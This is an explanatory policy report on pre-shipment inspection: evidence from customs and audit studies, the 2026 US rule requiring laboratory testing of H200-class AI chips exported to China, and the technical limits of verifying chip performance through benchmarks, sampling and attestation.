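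*Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, 2006) found that underinvoicing, which means declaring a price below the real one, increased in Argentina and Indonesia after inspection began and decreased in the Philippines. The paper's theoretical model may help to explain why results vary so much between countries. In the model, inspection can either raise or lower fraud, because it gives customs better information but also changes what importers and corrupt officers can gain by colluding.

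The Philippine result fits Yang's, since importers could have declared more honest prices on inspected goods while sending other goods through the zones. The Indonesian result is less certain. *Use of Internal Information, External Information Acquisition and Customs Underreporting* (Chalendard, 2015) summarises it as no effect. Argentina and Indonesia are among the 19 countries in Yang's average, so that average may well include some failures.

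Chalendard also analysed detailed import records from one sub-Saharan African country. The customs service asked that the country not be named. When inspectors examined an additional percentage point of a product's shipments, the gap between exporting countries' records and customs records fell by 0.7%. The estimated effect roughly doubled under a method intended to correct for how shipments were selected. Importers seem to have adjusted their declarations to match the inspection firm's valuation, as they were expected to under the law.

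Governments were paying inspection firms for price information while making little use of a cheaper source, these same records of their own. Underreporting was lower for frequently imported products, probably because customs officers already had a good idea of the usual price. Yet Chalendard knew of no customs service in sub-Saharan Africa that systematically compared new declarations with old ones.

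In *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of giving customs inspectors in Madagascar third-party valuation advice on high-risk import declarations. The advice raised findings of fraud by 21.7 percentage points and tax collection by 5.2 points. In a separate randomised trial, inspectors received detailed comments on the risks in some declarations. They reported more fraud but, according to a World Bank blog post, revenue changed little, especially on the declarations that should have yielded the most tax. Chalendard and colleagues concluded that corruption seemed to weaken the effect of better information.

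Corrupt officials can also adapt when an outsider takes over part of the process. Madagascar's rules required customs at its main port to assign declarations to inspectors at random, but according to *Corruption in Customs*, officials were manipulating the assignments. The declarations they steered to particular inspectors were more likely to involve tax evasion, yet those inspectors cleared them faster and reported less fraud. When a third party took over the assignments, a new form of manipulation appeared. The scheme cost the government about 3% of all the taxes it collected at the port, and a few inspectors accounted for most of the loss.

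*Committing to Civil Service Reform* (Johnson 2001), written for the World Bank, concludes that inspection will be "more of a fiscal burden than a panacea" if a government tries nothing else against customs corruption.

BIS could fail to use the private inspection reports it paid for, even though it doesn't have the problem of a customs service whose officers take bribes. The reports would add to its backlog of unfinished checks in China and Hong Kong unless it had enough people to read them and follow up.

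### When the inspected company chooses the inspector

The assumption so far that inspectors are honest is fairly reasonable in the classic system, because the importing government selects the firm and can replace it. Inspectors have a much stronger reason to be lenient when the company they inspect hires and pays them.

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the environmental regulator requires heavily polluting factories to get a yearly audit from a private firm. Each factory used to choose its auditor and pay the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. About half of them kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

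- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors partly according to how accurate their reports had been.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were more truthful under the new ones, so honest firms replacing dishonest ones can't explain the difference.

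The factories with the new audits also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The factories presumably responded because the regulator could act on accurate reports. In Pakistan or Madagascar, an official might have ignored a more accurate report.

The experiment is a limited guide to inspecting exports. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Cargo is also harder to reinspect than a factory chimney, which an engineer can revisit a few weeks later. A crate may already be on a plane by then, so inspectors would have to repeat the check before departure or find the goods again at their destination.

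Companies that can choose their auditor may also look for a cheap one. The European Union requires limited companies above a certain size to have their accounts audited. Breuer, Le and Vetter report in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that in Germany this rule made companies just above the size limit 63 percentage points more likely to get an audit. But those companies were much less likely to hire one of the four biggest accounting firms than one would expect from the choices of smaller companies that got audits voluntarily.

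Across the EU, when the share of companies that had to be audited rose by 10 percentage points, the number of audit firms grew by 7%, and many of the new firms were small. In Germany, the number of auditors increased but their average pay fell, which suggests that the audit requirement mainly created jobs for less qualified auditors. Breuer and colleagues found no significant benefits for productivity or tax collection.

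The size of an accounting firm is only a rough measure of its quality, and a small company may not need a global firm. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about any inspection scheme that lets companies choose among inspectors, as Kenya's does to some extent.

Inspectors may also cut corners to save money. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, studied this problem with two co-authors, using audits of factories that supplied a global clothing brand. The brand's own employees recorded more violations of its labour standards than outside auditors did. The outside auditors recorded more when the brand also used its own staff in the same market, and when it switched auditing firms between visits. These results suggest that outside firms work harder when someone else might find violations they missed, although a longer list of violations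 could sometimes reflect a stricter auditor rather than a more accurate one.

Palmarozzo also studied audits of companies' management systems, and found that auditors working remotely recorded fewer violations than those who visited in person. The remote auditors may have had more trouble gathering evidence. The finding is a reason to be cautious about the video inspections that SGS offers in some of its conformity programmes.

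### Pakistan's inspection contracts

A government that picks the inspection firm itself avoids the conflict of interest in Gujarat, but corrupt officials could award the contract in exchange for a bribe. Yang estimates that governments and importers paid inspection firms about $500 million a year worldwide in the 1990s, so the contracts were valuable.

Pakistan hired SGS and Cotecna in 1994, when Benazir Bhutto was prime minister. Prosecutors later alleged that the firms had paid commissions to offshore companies connected with Bhutto and her husband, Asif Ali Zardari, in return for the work. Bhutto and Zardari denied the allegation.

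No conviction in the case lasted. In April 1999 the Lahore High Court convicted Bhutto and her husband, Zardari, over the SGS contract and sentenced each to five years in prison. Pakistan's Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2001 because of bias in the trial, and ordered a new one. A Swiss magistrate convicted them of money laundering in 2003, but that ruling lapsed when they challenged it. Bhutto was assassinated in December 2007. Geneva's prosecutor closed the Swiss case in 2008, after Pakistan had withdrawn from it, and a Pakistani court acquitted Zardari in 2015.

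After Pakistan ended SGS's contract early, the company brought its own case at the World Bank's arbitration centre for investment disputes, arguing that the termination was unlawful and that Pakistan still owed it for inspections. Pakistan argued that SGS had not done the job properly. In 2003 the tribunal ruled that it could hear SGS's claims under an investment treaty but not its claims under the contract. The two sides settled before the tribunal decided who was right.

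None of this shows that SGS or Cotecna falsified inspections in Pakistan. Even if the bribery allegations were true, the inspectors might have valued the goods correctly. But an official who had taken money to award the contract would have had little reason to look for faults in the firm's work.

### Cotecna and the Oil-for-Food Programme

Cotecna later did work that was closer to export control. Between 1996 and 2003 the United Nations allowed Iraq, which was under sanctions, to sell oil and spend the money on food, medicine and other approved goods. The UN held the money in an account that Iraq's government could not draw on freely. In early 1999 Cotecna replaced Lloyd's Register as the firm that checked the goods.

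Cotecna's staff inspected goods at Iraq's entry points rather than before shipment, so they could confirm that the goods had reached Iraq, which an inspector at a foreign factory could not have done. They compared each delivery with the UN-approved contract, and the UN paid the supplier only after they had confirmed its arrival. This gave suppliers a strong reason to deliver. Other UN staff monitored how the goods were distributed inside the country.

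The biggest fraud in these purchases involved the price. An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reported in 2005 that Iraq's government had illegally collected about $1.8 billion through the programme, mostly from kickbacks on the goods it bought. Suppliers typically added about 10% to the price and passed the extra money back to the government. If a truck contained exactly what the contract listed, Cotecna would correctly confirm the delivery, and the UN would pay the inflated price.

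Cotecna replied that its job was to confirm that goods had arrived. Its contract did not require it to judge prices, and it had no power to stop goods that entered Iraq outside the programme. That is a fair defence, since the UN had decided what the inspectors should check. But price comparison was a standard part of Cotecna's work for customs services, so the UN could have asked for it.

The inquiry also looked into how Cotecna got the contract. The company had employed Kojo Annan, the son of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, and the inquiry found that Cotecna had concealed payments to him after he was supposed to have left. The inquiry did not find enough evidence to conclude that the Secretary-General had influenced the choice of firm. Cotecna, which had offered the lowest price, maintained that it had won the contract fairly.

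## How does the US laboratory test for China-bound chips work?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses to license exports of advanced AI chips to China. Since 15 January 2026, it has considered applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before export. BIS set out the conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which it issued without first inviting public comment.

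### Which chips qualify

A chip must fall below two limits. Its total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed used in US export controls, must be less than 21,000. Its "total DRAM bandwidth", the rate at which the processor exchanges data with its main memory, must be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 can do 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

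TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from looking faster just because it works on shorter numbers. The H200 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same.

BIS calculates TPP from the speed a chip can reach without skipping zeros. Nvidia advertises a higher 16-bit speed for the H200, 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is only possible when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. That speed would give a TPP of 31,664, well over the limit.

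The table compares the published figures for the two chips that BIS names as examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, with the limits.

| Quantity | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 20,918 | below 21,000 |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | 6,000 GB/s | below 6,500 GB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth | about 1,028 GB/s | about 1,024 GB/s | figure in the licence application |
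| Memory in the chip package | 141 GB | 256 GB | figure in the licence application |

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips and the rest of the server, counting both directions. For the H200, it is 900 GB/s to other AI chips plus 128 GB/s to the server. BIS sets no ceiling for interconnect bandwidth or memory capacity. The exporter declares both, and the laboratory checks that the chips do not exceed the declared figures.

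An H200 would have to be about a third faster to reach the TPP limit, but an MI325X only 0.4% faster. Nvidia's newer B200 is far over both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

The exception covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial. The same presumption applies to chips shipped to China directly from a third country.

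### What the exporter must certify

The laboratory test is one of nine certifications in the application. In the others, the exporter must cover the following points:

- **Supply.** The sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Exports of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could export up to 200,000.
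- **Use.** The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no prohibited party will get access to them, including over the internet.
- **Remote users.** The exporter lists any cloud customers who are based in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose parent company is.
- **Security.** The exporter describes how the recipient will protect the building and screen its customers.

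A recipient that rents out computing power must also agree not to pass on AI models trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS authorises it.

The exporter must also declare the chip's technical figures, including its peak power consumption, and explain any changes since launch. This guards against a manufacturer quietly improving a chip while keeping the same name.

The laboratory checks only the technical figures. BIS plans to routinely confirm the other statements by whatever methods it considers appropriate. But many of them are promises about what a company in China will do later, and BIS has limited means of checking those.

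### Who may run the test

A testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its testing fee. It must also have the expertise to check the four quantities in the table.

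These conditions exclude the main inspection firms themselves, because SGS and Cotecna are Swiss, Bureau Veritas is French and Intertek is British. But an American subsidiary of one of them might qualify, since the ownership condition excludes only labs with parent companies from embargoed countries or Macau.

The exporter picks a laboratory that seems to meet the criteria and gives BIS its name and address. BIS does not require accreditation or advance approval, but it can disqualify any laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters who use a disqualified laboratory lose access to case-by-case review until they tell BIS they have chosen another. The rule has no provision for chips that a disqualified laboratory has already certified.

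### From application to export

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 1,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shenzhen. It applies through BIS's online licensing system, declares the chip's specifications and makes the nine certifications. At this stage, it only has to commit to providing the laboratory's certificate later. BIS and other agencies then decide whether to grant the licence.

After BIS approves the licence, Nvidia sends the chips to its chosen laboratory, which tests some of them and certifies that the technical details in the application are accurate. Nvidia must send the certificate to BIS before exporting the chips but does not have to wait for BIS to read it. The test therefore stops a bad shipment only if the laboratory refuses to certify it.

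The rule does not expressly require the laboratory to tell BIS about a failed test. Unlike Kenya's programme, it also does not stop an exporter from trying another laboratory afterwards.

### The detour and the 25% tariff

Factories in Taiwan make the H200's processor. Because the laboratory must test the chips in the United States, an H200 bound for Shenzhen has to cross the Pacific twice.

The US government collects a 25% tariff on the chips' value when they enter the country, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the route through the United States as a way to collect this money, under an arrangement between President Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The government may charge the tariff on entry because the US Constitution forbids taxes on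 exports.

Sending the chips through the United States for testing helps enforcement, although a laboratory in Taiwan could have measured them just as accurately. It brings the chips under American jurisdiction, so BIS doesn't need another government's permission to inspect them, and prosecutors could more easily pursue a laboratory that issued a false certificate.

### How a laboratory could measure a chip

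BIS lists the quantities to check but prescribes no test method. A laboratory would probably use the kinds of benchmarks that engineers use to compare AI chips.

To measure speed, the laboratory could have the chip multiply two large grids of numbers, which is the main operation in training and running AI models. Multiplying two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*n*³ operations. If *n* is 16,384, that is 8.8 trillion operations, which an H200 at its full 16-bit speed would finish in 8.9 milliseconds. A chip that takes 12 milliseconds is running at about 733 trillion operations per second, a TPP of about 11,700. The laboratory would repeat the test many times, with numbers of different bit lengths, and record the chip's temperature, clock speed and power use.

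The measured speed will normally be below the published one because real chips lose time moving data and slow down to limit heat. TPP, however, is defined by the theoretical maximum, which the laboratory could estimate from the chip's design. An H200 has 132 processing blocks, each of which can do 4,096 operations per clock tick. At 1.83 billion ticks a second, that is about 989 trillion operations per second. But the laboratory would be relying on Nvidia's documents and on data read from the chip itself.

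Memory bandwidth is simpler to measure. The laboratory times how long the processor takes to copy a block of data much larger than its small internal memory. Copying 40 GB means reading 40 GB and writing 40 GB, so an H200 at its full 4,800 GB/s would take about 17 milliseconds.

To check memory capacity, the laboratory could write a different value to every address and read them all back. If a chip has less memory than it reports, some values will overwrite others.

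Measuring interconnect bandwidth requires at least two chips, because the test sends data between them in both directions over every link at once. The laboratory would also have to measure the connection to the server. If the chips arrive as separate modules, the laboratory would first have to install them in a test server, which would probably take longer than the measurements.

These methods suit a buyer who fears getting less than promised. BIS worries instead that a chip is more powerful than the exporter declared. A benchmark can prove that a chip is at least as fast as the result, but it can't rule out a higher top speed, because firmware, for instance, might slow the chip during the test.

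The benchmarks should still catch a simple substitution, such as B200s in a shipment of H200s. Even at 70% of its theoretical speed, a B200 would score a TPP of about 25,000, well above anything an H200 can reach. The MI325X is so close to the limit that benchmarks probably couldn't show whether its theoretical TPP is 20,900 or 21,100, so the laboratory would have to trust AMD's figures.

### How many chips to test

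The laboratory must review every shipment, but it does not have to review every chip. In the explanatory text that precedes the regulation, BIS allows "a representative sampling of a batch of semiconductors chosen by the lab". It sets no minimum sample size.

Suppose that 10 chips in the shipment of 1,000 are not what the exporter declared, and the laboratory picks 50 at random. It misses the problem only if all 10 wrong chips are among the 950 it leaves untested. The first wrong chip has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being there, the second then has a 949 in 999 chance, and so on:

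950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991 ≈ 0.60

The laboratory therefore has about a 40% chance of finding at least one wrong chip. To get a 95% chance, it would have to test 258 chips, more than a quarter of the shipment. The table shows the chance for different sample sizes from 1,000 chips, assuming the test always detects a wrong chip.

| Chips tested | 1 wrong chip | 10 wrong chips | 100 wrong chips |
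|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 40% | over 99% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| 258 | 26% | 95% | over 99% |

A sample of 50 is therefore likely to reveal large-scale substitution but can easily miss a few wrong chips. If all 50 pass, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that no more than about 56 of the 1,000 chips are wrong.

Inspectors can test a smaller share of the chips in a large order. If 1% of a shipment of 100,000 chips were wrong, a random sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample hardly has to grow with the shipment because this chance depends mainly on the proportion of wrong chips. A few wrong chips would matter little to China's total computing power, but 1,000 might matter more, so a sample of 300 from each large shipment seems a reasonable minimum.

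This arithmetic works only if the sample is random. Eight H200s typically share a board, so testing whole boards would be convenient. Suppose the 1,000 chips are on 125 boards and the 10 wrong ones are all on two of them. A laboratory that tests every chip on seven randomly chosen boards, or 56 chips, has only an 11% chance of finding a wrong one, compared with about 44% if it picks 56 chips individually. The chance could fall to zero if the exporter chose the boards, so BIS was right to give the choice to the laboratory. However, BIS requires the sample to be "representative", which is a looser requirement than "random".

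BIS also doesn't require the laboratory to seal the crates, record the chips' serial numbers or repeat the test if the exporter waits months to ship, so the agency could have trouble proving that the chips shipped were the ones the laboratory tested.

### How it differs from classic inspection

The January rule borrows the idea of pre-shipment inspection, but almost every role in the arrangement changes.

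| | Classic inspection | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the check | Importing government | Exporting government |
| Who picks the firm | Usually the importing government | Exporter |
| Who pays | Importing government or importer | Presumably the exporter |
| What the firm certifies | Description and quantity, often price or product standards | Speed, memory and interconnect figures |
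| Who gets the certificate | Importer, who shows it to customs | Exporter, who sends it to BIS |

Both exporter and buyer want the shipment to pass, and the exporter picks the laboratory, much as the factories in Gujarat picked their own auditors, who were lenient. BIS guards against leniency by banning financial ties and threatening disqualification, but it didn't adopt the random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements tested in Gujarat.

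The comparison may be unfair to the laboratories. A factory in Gujarat could save money by polluting, whereas Nvidia would gain little by hiding B200s in a shipment of H200s and would risk its whole export business. A large chipmaker probably has less incentive to cheat than a small reseller with few other customers to lose.

Unlike a classic inspector, the laboratory doesn't have to count the goods, so its certificate need not show whether a shipment contains 1,000 chips or 1,200.

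### What has happened since January

Few chips reached China in the first half of 2026, mainly because of decisions in Beijing. Nvidia had sold no H200s there under the new policy by late February. By mid-May the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, but nothing had shipped, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that Beijing had told Chinese technology companies to pause their orders while it reviewed how to reduce their dependence on American chips.

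The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Nvidia previously had permission to sell in China, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, by the Berlin research institute MERICS. H200s would help Chinese companies train better models, but large imports would take customers away from Chinese chipmakers. To balance these goals, Beijing allowed a few leading AI companies to buy H200s in limited amounts.

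On 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was understood to have US permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

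Sales then rose sharply for one quarter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $50,000 a chip, that would be 48,000 chips. These sales were only about 2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter.

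In mid-November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Its forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Technopolis News reported that China had already been refusing most deliveries. At the start of December 2026 the laboratory test therefore still applied, but Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips it covered.

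BIS has meanwhile tightened other controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H200s. The firm's list of the main changes omits the January test, so the test appears to remain in force.

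### Who tested the chips?

No laboratory's name seems to be public. Exporters must identify their laboratory to BIS, but BIS doesn't have to publish the name. If Nvidia followed the rule, a laboratory tested samples from every shipment that made up the $2.4 billion in sales. Without the sample sizes, methods and results, outsiders can't tell whether those tests were thorough.

One of the companies BIS approved, New Matrix, has permission to build H200s into AI servers. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish translation of a New York Times investigation, describes a visit to the company's registered address in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing. The reporters found an empty grey shell, with wires hanging where the lights should have been. New Matrix was 17 months old and did not appear in the building's directory.

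New Matrix's owner has links to Wise Road, a Chinese investment fund that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2024, according to *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the investigation. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected with the fund, but no government has confirmed this. An empty registered office is weak evidence by itself, since a young company might work somewhere else.

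Like New Matrix, the approved company Maginfra was a doubtful case. It shares patents and staff with Inspur, a server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026). The article, a summary of the New York Times reporting, puts the number of licensed companies at about two dozen.

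BIS may have approved some of these companies in a hurry. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

Even a perfect laboratory test would not have exposed any of these problems, because an H200 bound for New Matrix has the same speed and memory as one bound for Tencent, and the laboratory has no duty to investigate the buyer. A classic inspection firm would probably have missed them too, since it works from the address in the documents, and the reporters learned that the office was empty only by going to Beijing.

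## What can an inspector confirm without seeing inside the product?

An inspector can confirm much about an AI chip without opening it, including who made it and that it runs at least as fast as declared. It is much harder to confirm that the chip can't run faster than declared or that it has no hidden functions. What the inspector can confirm depends on whether the crate must stay sealed, whether anyone may switch the chip on, and how much of the design the manufacturer will disclose.

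### If the crate stays sealed

Suppose fifty crates are waiting at an airport, and each should hold a server with eight H200s. Without opening them, an inspector can read the labels, compare the serial numbers with the invoice, and ask the manufacturer which model each number belongs to. This catches mistakes and careless fraud. But a smuggler can copy a genuine serial number onto a new label, and the copy will pass unless someone also finds the original.

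According to Avellar and Grunewald, the 2026 indictment over the Super Micro servers alleges that the defendants sent the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to look for signs of tampering on the stickers and to check that the equipment works, which requires opening the crate.

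Weighing a crate would expose a crude substitution, such as tea in place of servers, but not a careful one. The H100 and H200 come on modules of the same size and differ mainly in memory, so servers with either chip weigh almost the same. Anyone who builds a replica server can also add metal to match the real one's weight.

A cargo X-ray shows whether a crate contains something shaped like a server, with heat sinks and power supplies in the right places. It would probably expose an empty case, but it can't identify the chips. A laboratory X-ray machine shows more detail. An H200 has one large processor and six stacks of memory, while a B200 has two processors and eight stacks, so a good image of the bare module should distinguish them. Laboratory X-ray machines can't show the circuits themselves. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and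 colleagues, 2026) notes that circuit features of about 50 nanometres are much too small for X-ray imaging, and the smallest features of an H200 are smaller still.

If a laboratory tested a server and then put a tamper-evident seal on its case, officials could later confirm that it was the same machine and that nobody had opened it. Without the test, the seal would not show what was inside.

The seal can be very simple. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues mention adhesive glitter and photographs as a way to identify individual chips. The flakes settle in a random, hard-to-copy pattern that an inspector can compare with the earlier photograph. But Harack and colleagues warn that any anti-tamper measure is very difficult to secure against a state that will spend heavily to defeat it. An owner may also have a good reason to open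 a server, such as replacing a failed part, so a broken seal is a reason to look inside but doesn't prove a swap.

### If the inspector may switch the chip on

Switching on the server would immediately expose a non-working replica. A laboratory can then measure speed, memory and links to other chips, as the January rule requires. It can also run the same programs on the chip being inspected and on an H200 it already trusts, then compare their speed, power use and temperature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests this kind of comparison as an approximate check on a manufacturer's specifications.

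The chip can also identify itself through attestation, in which it uses a secret key to sign a report of its identity and firmware state. Nvidia built this feature for cloud customers, who want to know what software a remote machine is running before they trust it with their data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation on Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B200. The H100 and H200 have it too.

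Attestation relies on pairs of keys. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, and *EnclaveX* (2026) describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a unique secret key into the chip. It also issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
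2. When the chip starts, permanent built-in code loads the firmware and checks Nvidia's signature on it. The chip computes a "measurement" of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware at all. It combines this with its built-in secret to make a second key for signing reports.
3. The inspector's computer sends a challenge, which is a random number it has not used before.
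4. The chip replies with a signed report containing that number and 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. Because the number is new, nobody can pass off a recording of an old reply.
5. The inspector's computer checks the signature through a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's own. It also asks an Nvidia online service whether the company has revoked any of them.
6. The computer downloads Nvidia's list of correct measurements for that firmware version and compares them with the report. If they differ, the chip is not in the expected state.

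A replica would fail the check because it has no genuine key. A B200 with an H200 sticker should fail too, because one of the five certificates is specific to the chip model. The check doesn't need a long benchmark, so an inspector could run it on every chip in a working server instead of testing a sample.

The inspector could also record each chip's public key as a serial number that can't be faked by relabeling the chip. Harack and colleagues discuss a registry of chips based on such keys, but they say there are serious open questions about how well the matching secret keys resist theft. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another device impersonate that chip.

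### Whom the inspector has to trust

An inspector who relies on attestation mostly trusts the manufacturer. Nvidia installs the keys, signs the certificates, runs the revocation service and publishes the list of correct measurements. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls such mechanisms strong, but notes that they require trust in the vendor's keys. It proposes instead to identify a chip by small differences in its memory timing, which needs no key from the manufacturer. That might help an inspector recognise a chip they have seen before, but it wouldn't show what firmware the chip is running.

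An inspector can reasonably trust Nvidia when the suspect is a reseller, because a reseller can't forge Nvidia's signature. But if Nvidia is the exporter, trusting it to check its own declaration is circular. A matching measurement then shows only that the chip is running the firmware Nvidia says it should run. Someone has to read the firmware's source code to learn what it does.

Baker and colleagues consider the harder case, in which the inspector doesn't trust the chip's designer at all. Malicious firmware might report a false measurement of itself. The designer could also abuse its authority to sign firmware updates, or supply false reference measurements. Baker and colleagues suggest the two sides could create the reference measurements together by running an approved start-up on a system they both trust.

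Outsiders can check only part of Nvidia's system for themselves. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports an attempt to read about four million positions in an H100's control registers, the small memories that hold its settings. With the chip in its protected mode, 1,042 of them still returned a nonzero value. The researchers could not tell what most of these registers did, because Nvidia keeps the specifications secret. They did not show that any of the registers was dangerous, but they asked Nvidia to explain them.

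Attestation also shows the chip's state only at the moment of the challenge. If Nvidia signed a different version of the firmware a month later, the owner could install it. Baker and colleagues list ways to check that approved firmware stays in place, including challenges at random times and a hardware counter that records any time the chip runs without that firmware. But these methods require continuing contact with the chip after export.

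### Why a speed test cannot prove a limit

BIS limits how fast a chip can be, but a benchmark shows only that the chip can run at least as fast as the result. A result at or above the limit therefore proves that the chip breaks the rule, but a lower result doesn't prove that it complies. If a laboratory measures a TPP of 14,000, the chip may be an ordinary H200, whose true TPP is 15,832, or a throttled chip capable of 25,000.

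A chip could plausibly perform below its full capability, since manufacturers routinely sell chips with some parts switched off. Few large chips leave the factory without a defect, so designers include spare processing units and disable the ones they don't need. The full design behind the H200 has 144 processing blocks, of which 132 are active. With all 144 running at the declared clock speed, its TPP would be about 17,300, still below the limit of 21,000.

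AMD's MI325X is a closer case. It has 304 active processing units out of 320, which give it a TPP of 20,918. With all of them active, the figure would be:

20,918 × 320/304 ≈ 22,019

That is over the limit. Some of the 16 spare units are presumably defective, and there is no public evidence that anyone can switch them back on. But whether the MI325X qualifies under the January rule depends on how AMD disabled them, which a speed test can't reveal. A manufacturer can disable units by burning out a fuse, which is normally permanent, or in firmware, which someone might replace.

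Customers have replaced a product's firmware before. In 2010, AMD launched the Radeon HD 6950, a graphics card with some of its processing units disabled. Buyers soon found that on many cards they could activate these units by loading the firmware of the more expensive HD 6970.

Nvidia has also restricted chips to comply with export controls. After the October 2022 controls, it offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the links to other chips slowed from 600 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Nvidia said the A800 could not be programmed to exceed the American limit. A laboratory could have confirmed the declared speed by measuring it, but to confirm Nvidia's claim about programming, it would have had to find out how the company slowed the links.

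A chip can behave differently depending on the program it is running. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that detected a common type of cryptocurrency mining and ran it at about half speed, so that the cards would stay available for gamers. A few weeks later, Nvidia accidentally released a software update that removed the restriction. A chip could in principle detect a laboratory's benchmark in the same way, although no export case of this kind is publicly known.

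An inspector can still narrow the range of possible speeds. The laboratory could write its own test programs, raise the clock speed and try other firmware. Each failed attempt to exceed the limit makes hidden extra speed less likely but doesn't rule it out. An X-ray that shows how many memory stacks a chip has can also rule out very high memory bandwidths, but not always everything above the limit. The H200 has six stacks and is sold as a 4,800 GB/s chip, but the fastest stacks of that generation can each move about 1,200 GB/s. Six of them could reach 7,200 GB/s, which is above the limit of 6,500 GB/s.

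### Destroying a few chips to examine the rest

A laboratory can find a firmer upper limit on a chip's performance by taking the chip apart. It strips off the layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and reconstructs the circuit from the images. According to Baker and colleagues, the semiconductor industry already uses these methods in fault investigations and intellectual property disputes. The laboratory could count the arithmetic units, including disabled ones, and calculate the maximum number of operations the chip could do per clock cycle. It would still have to establish the highest clock speed, perhaps from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

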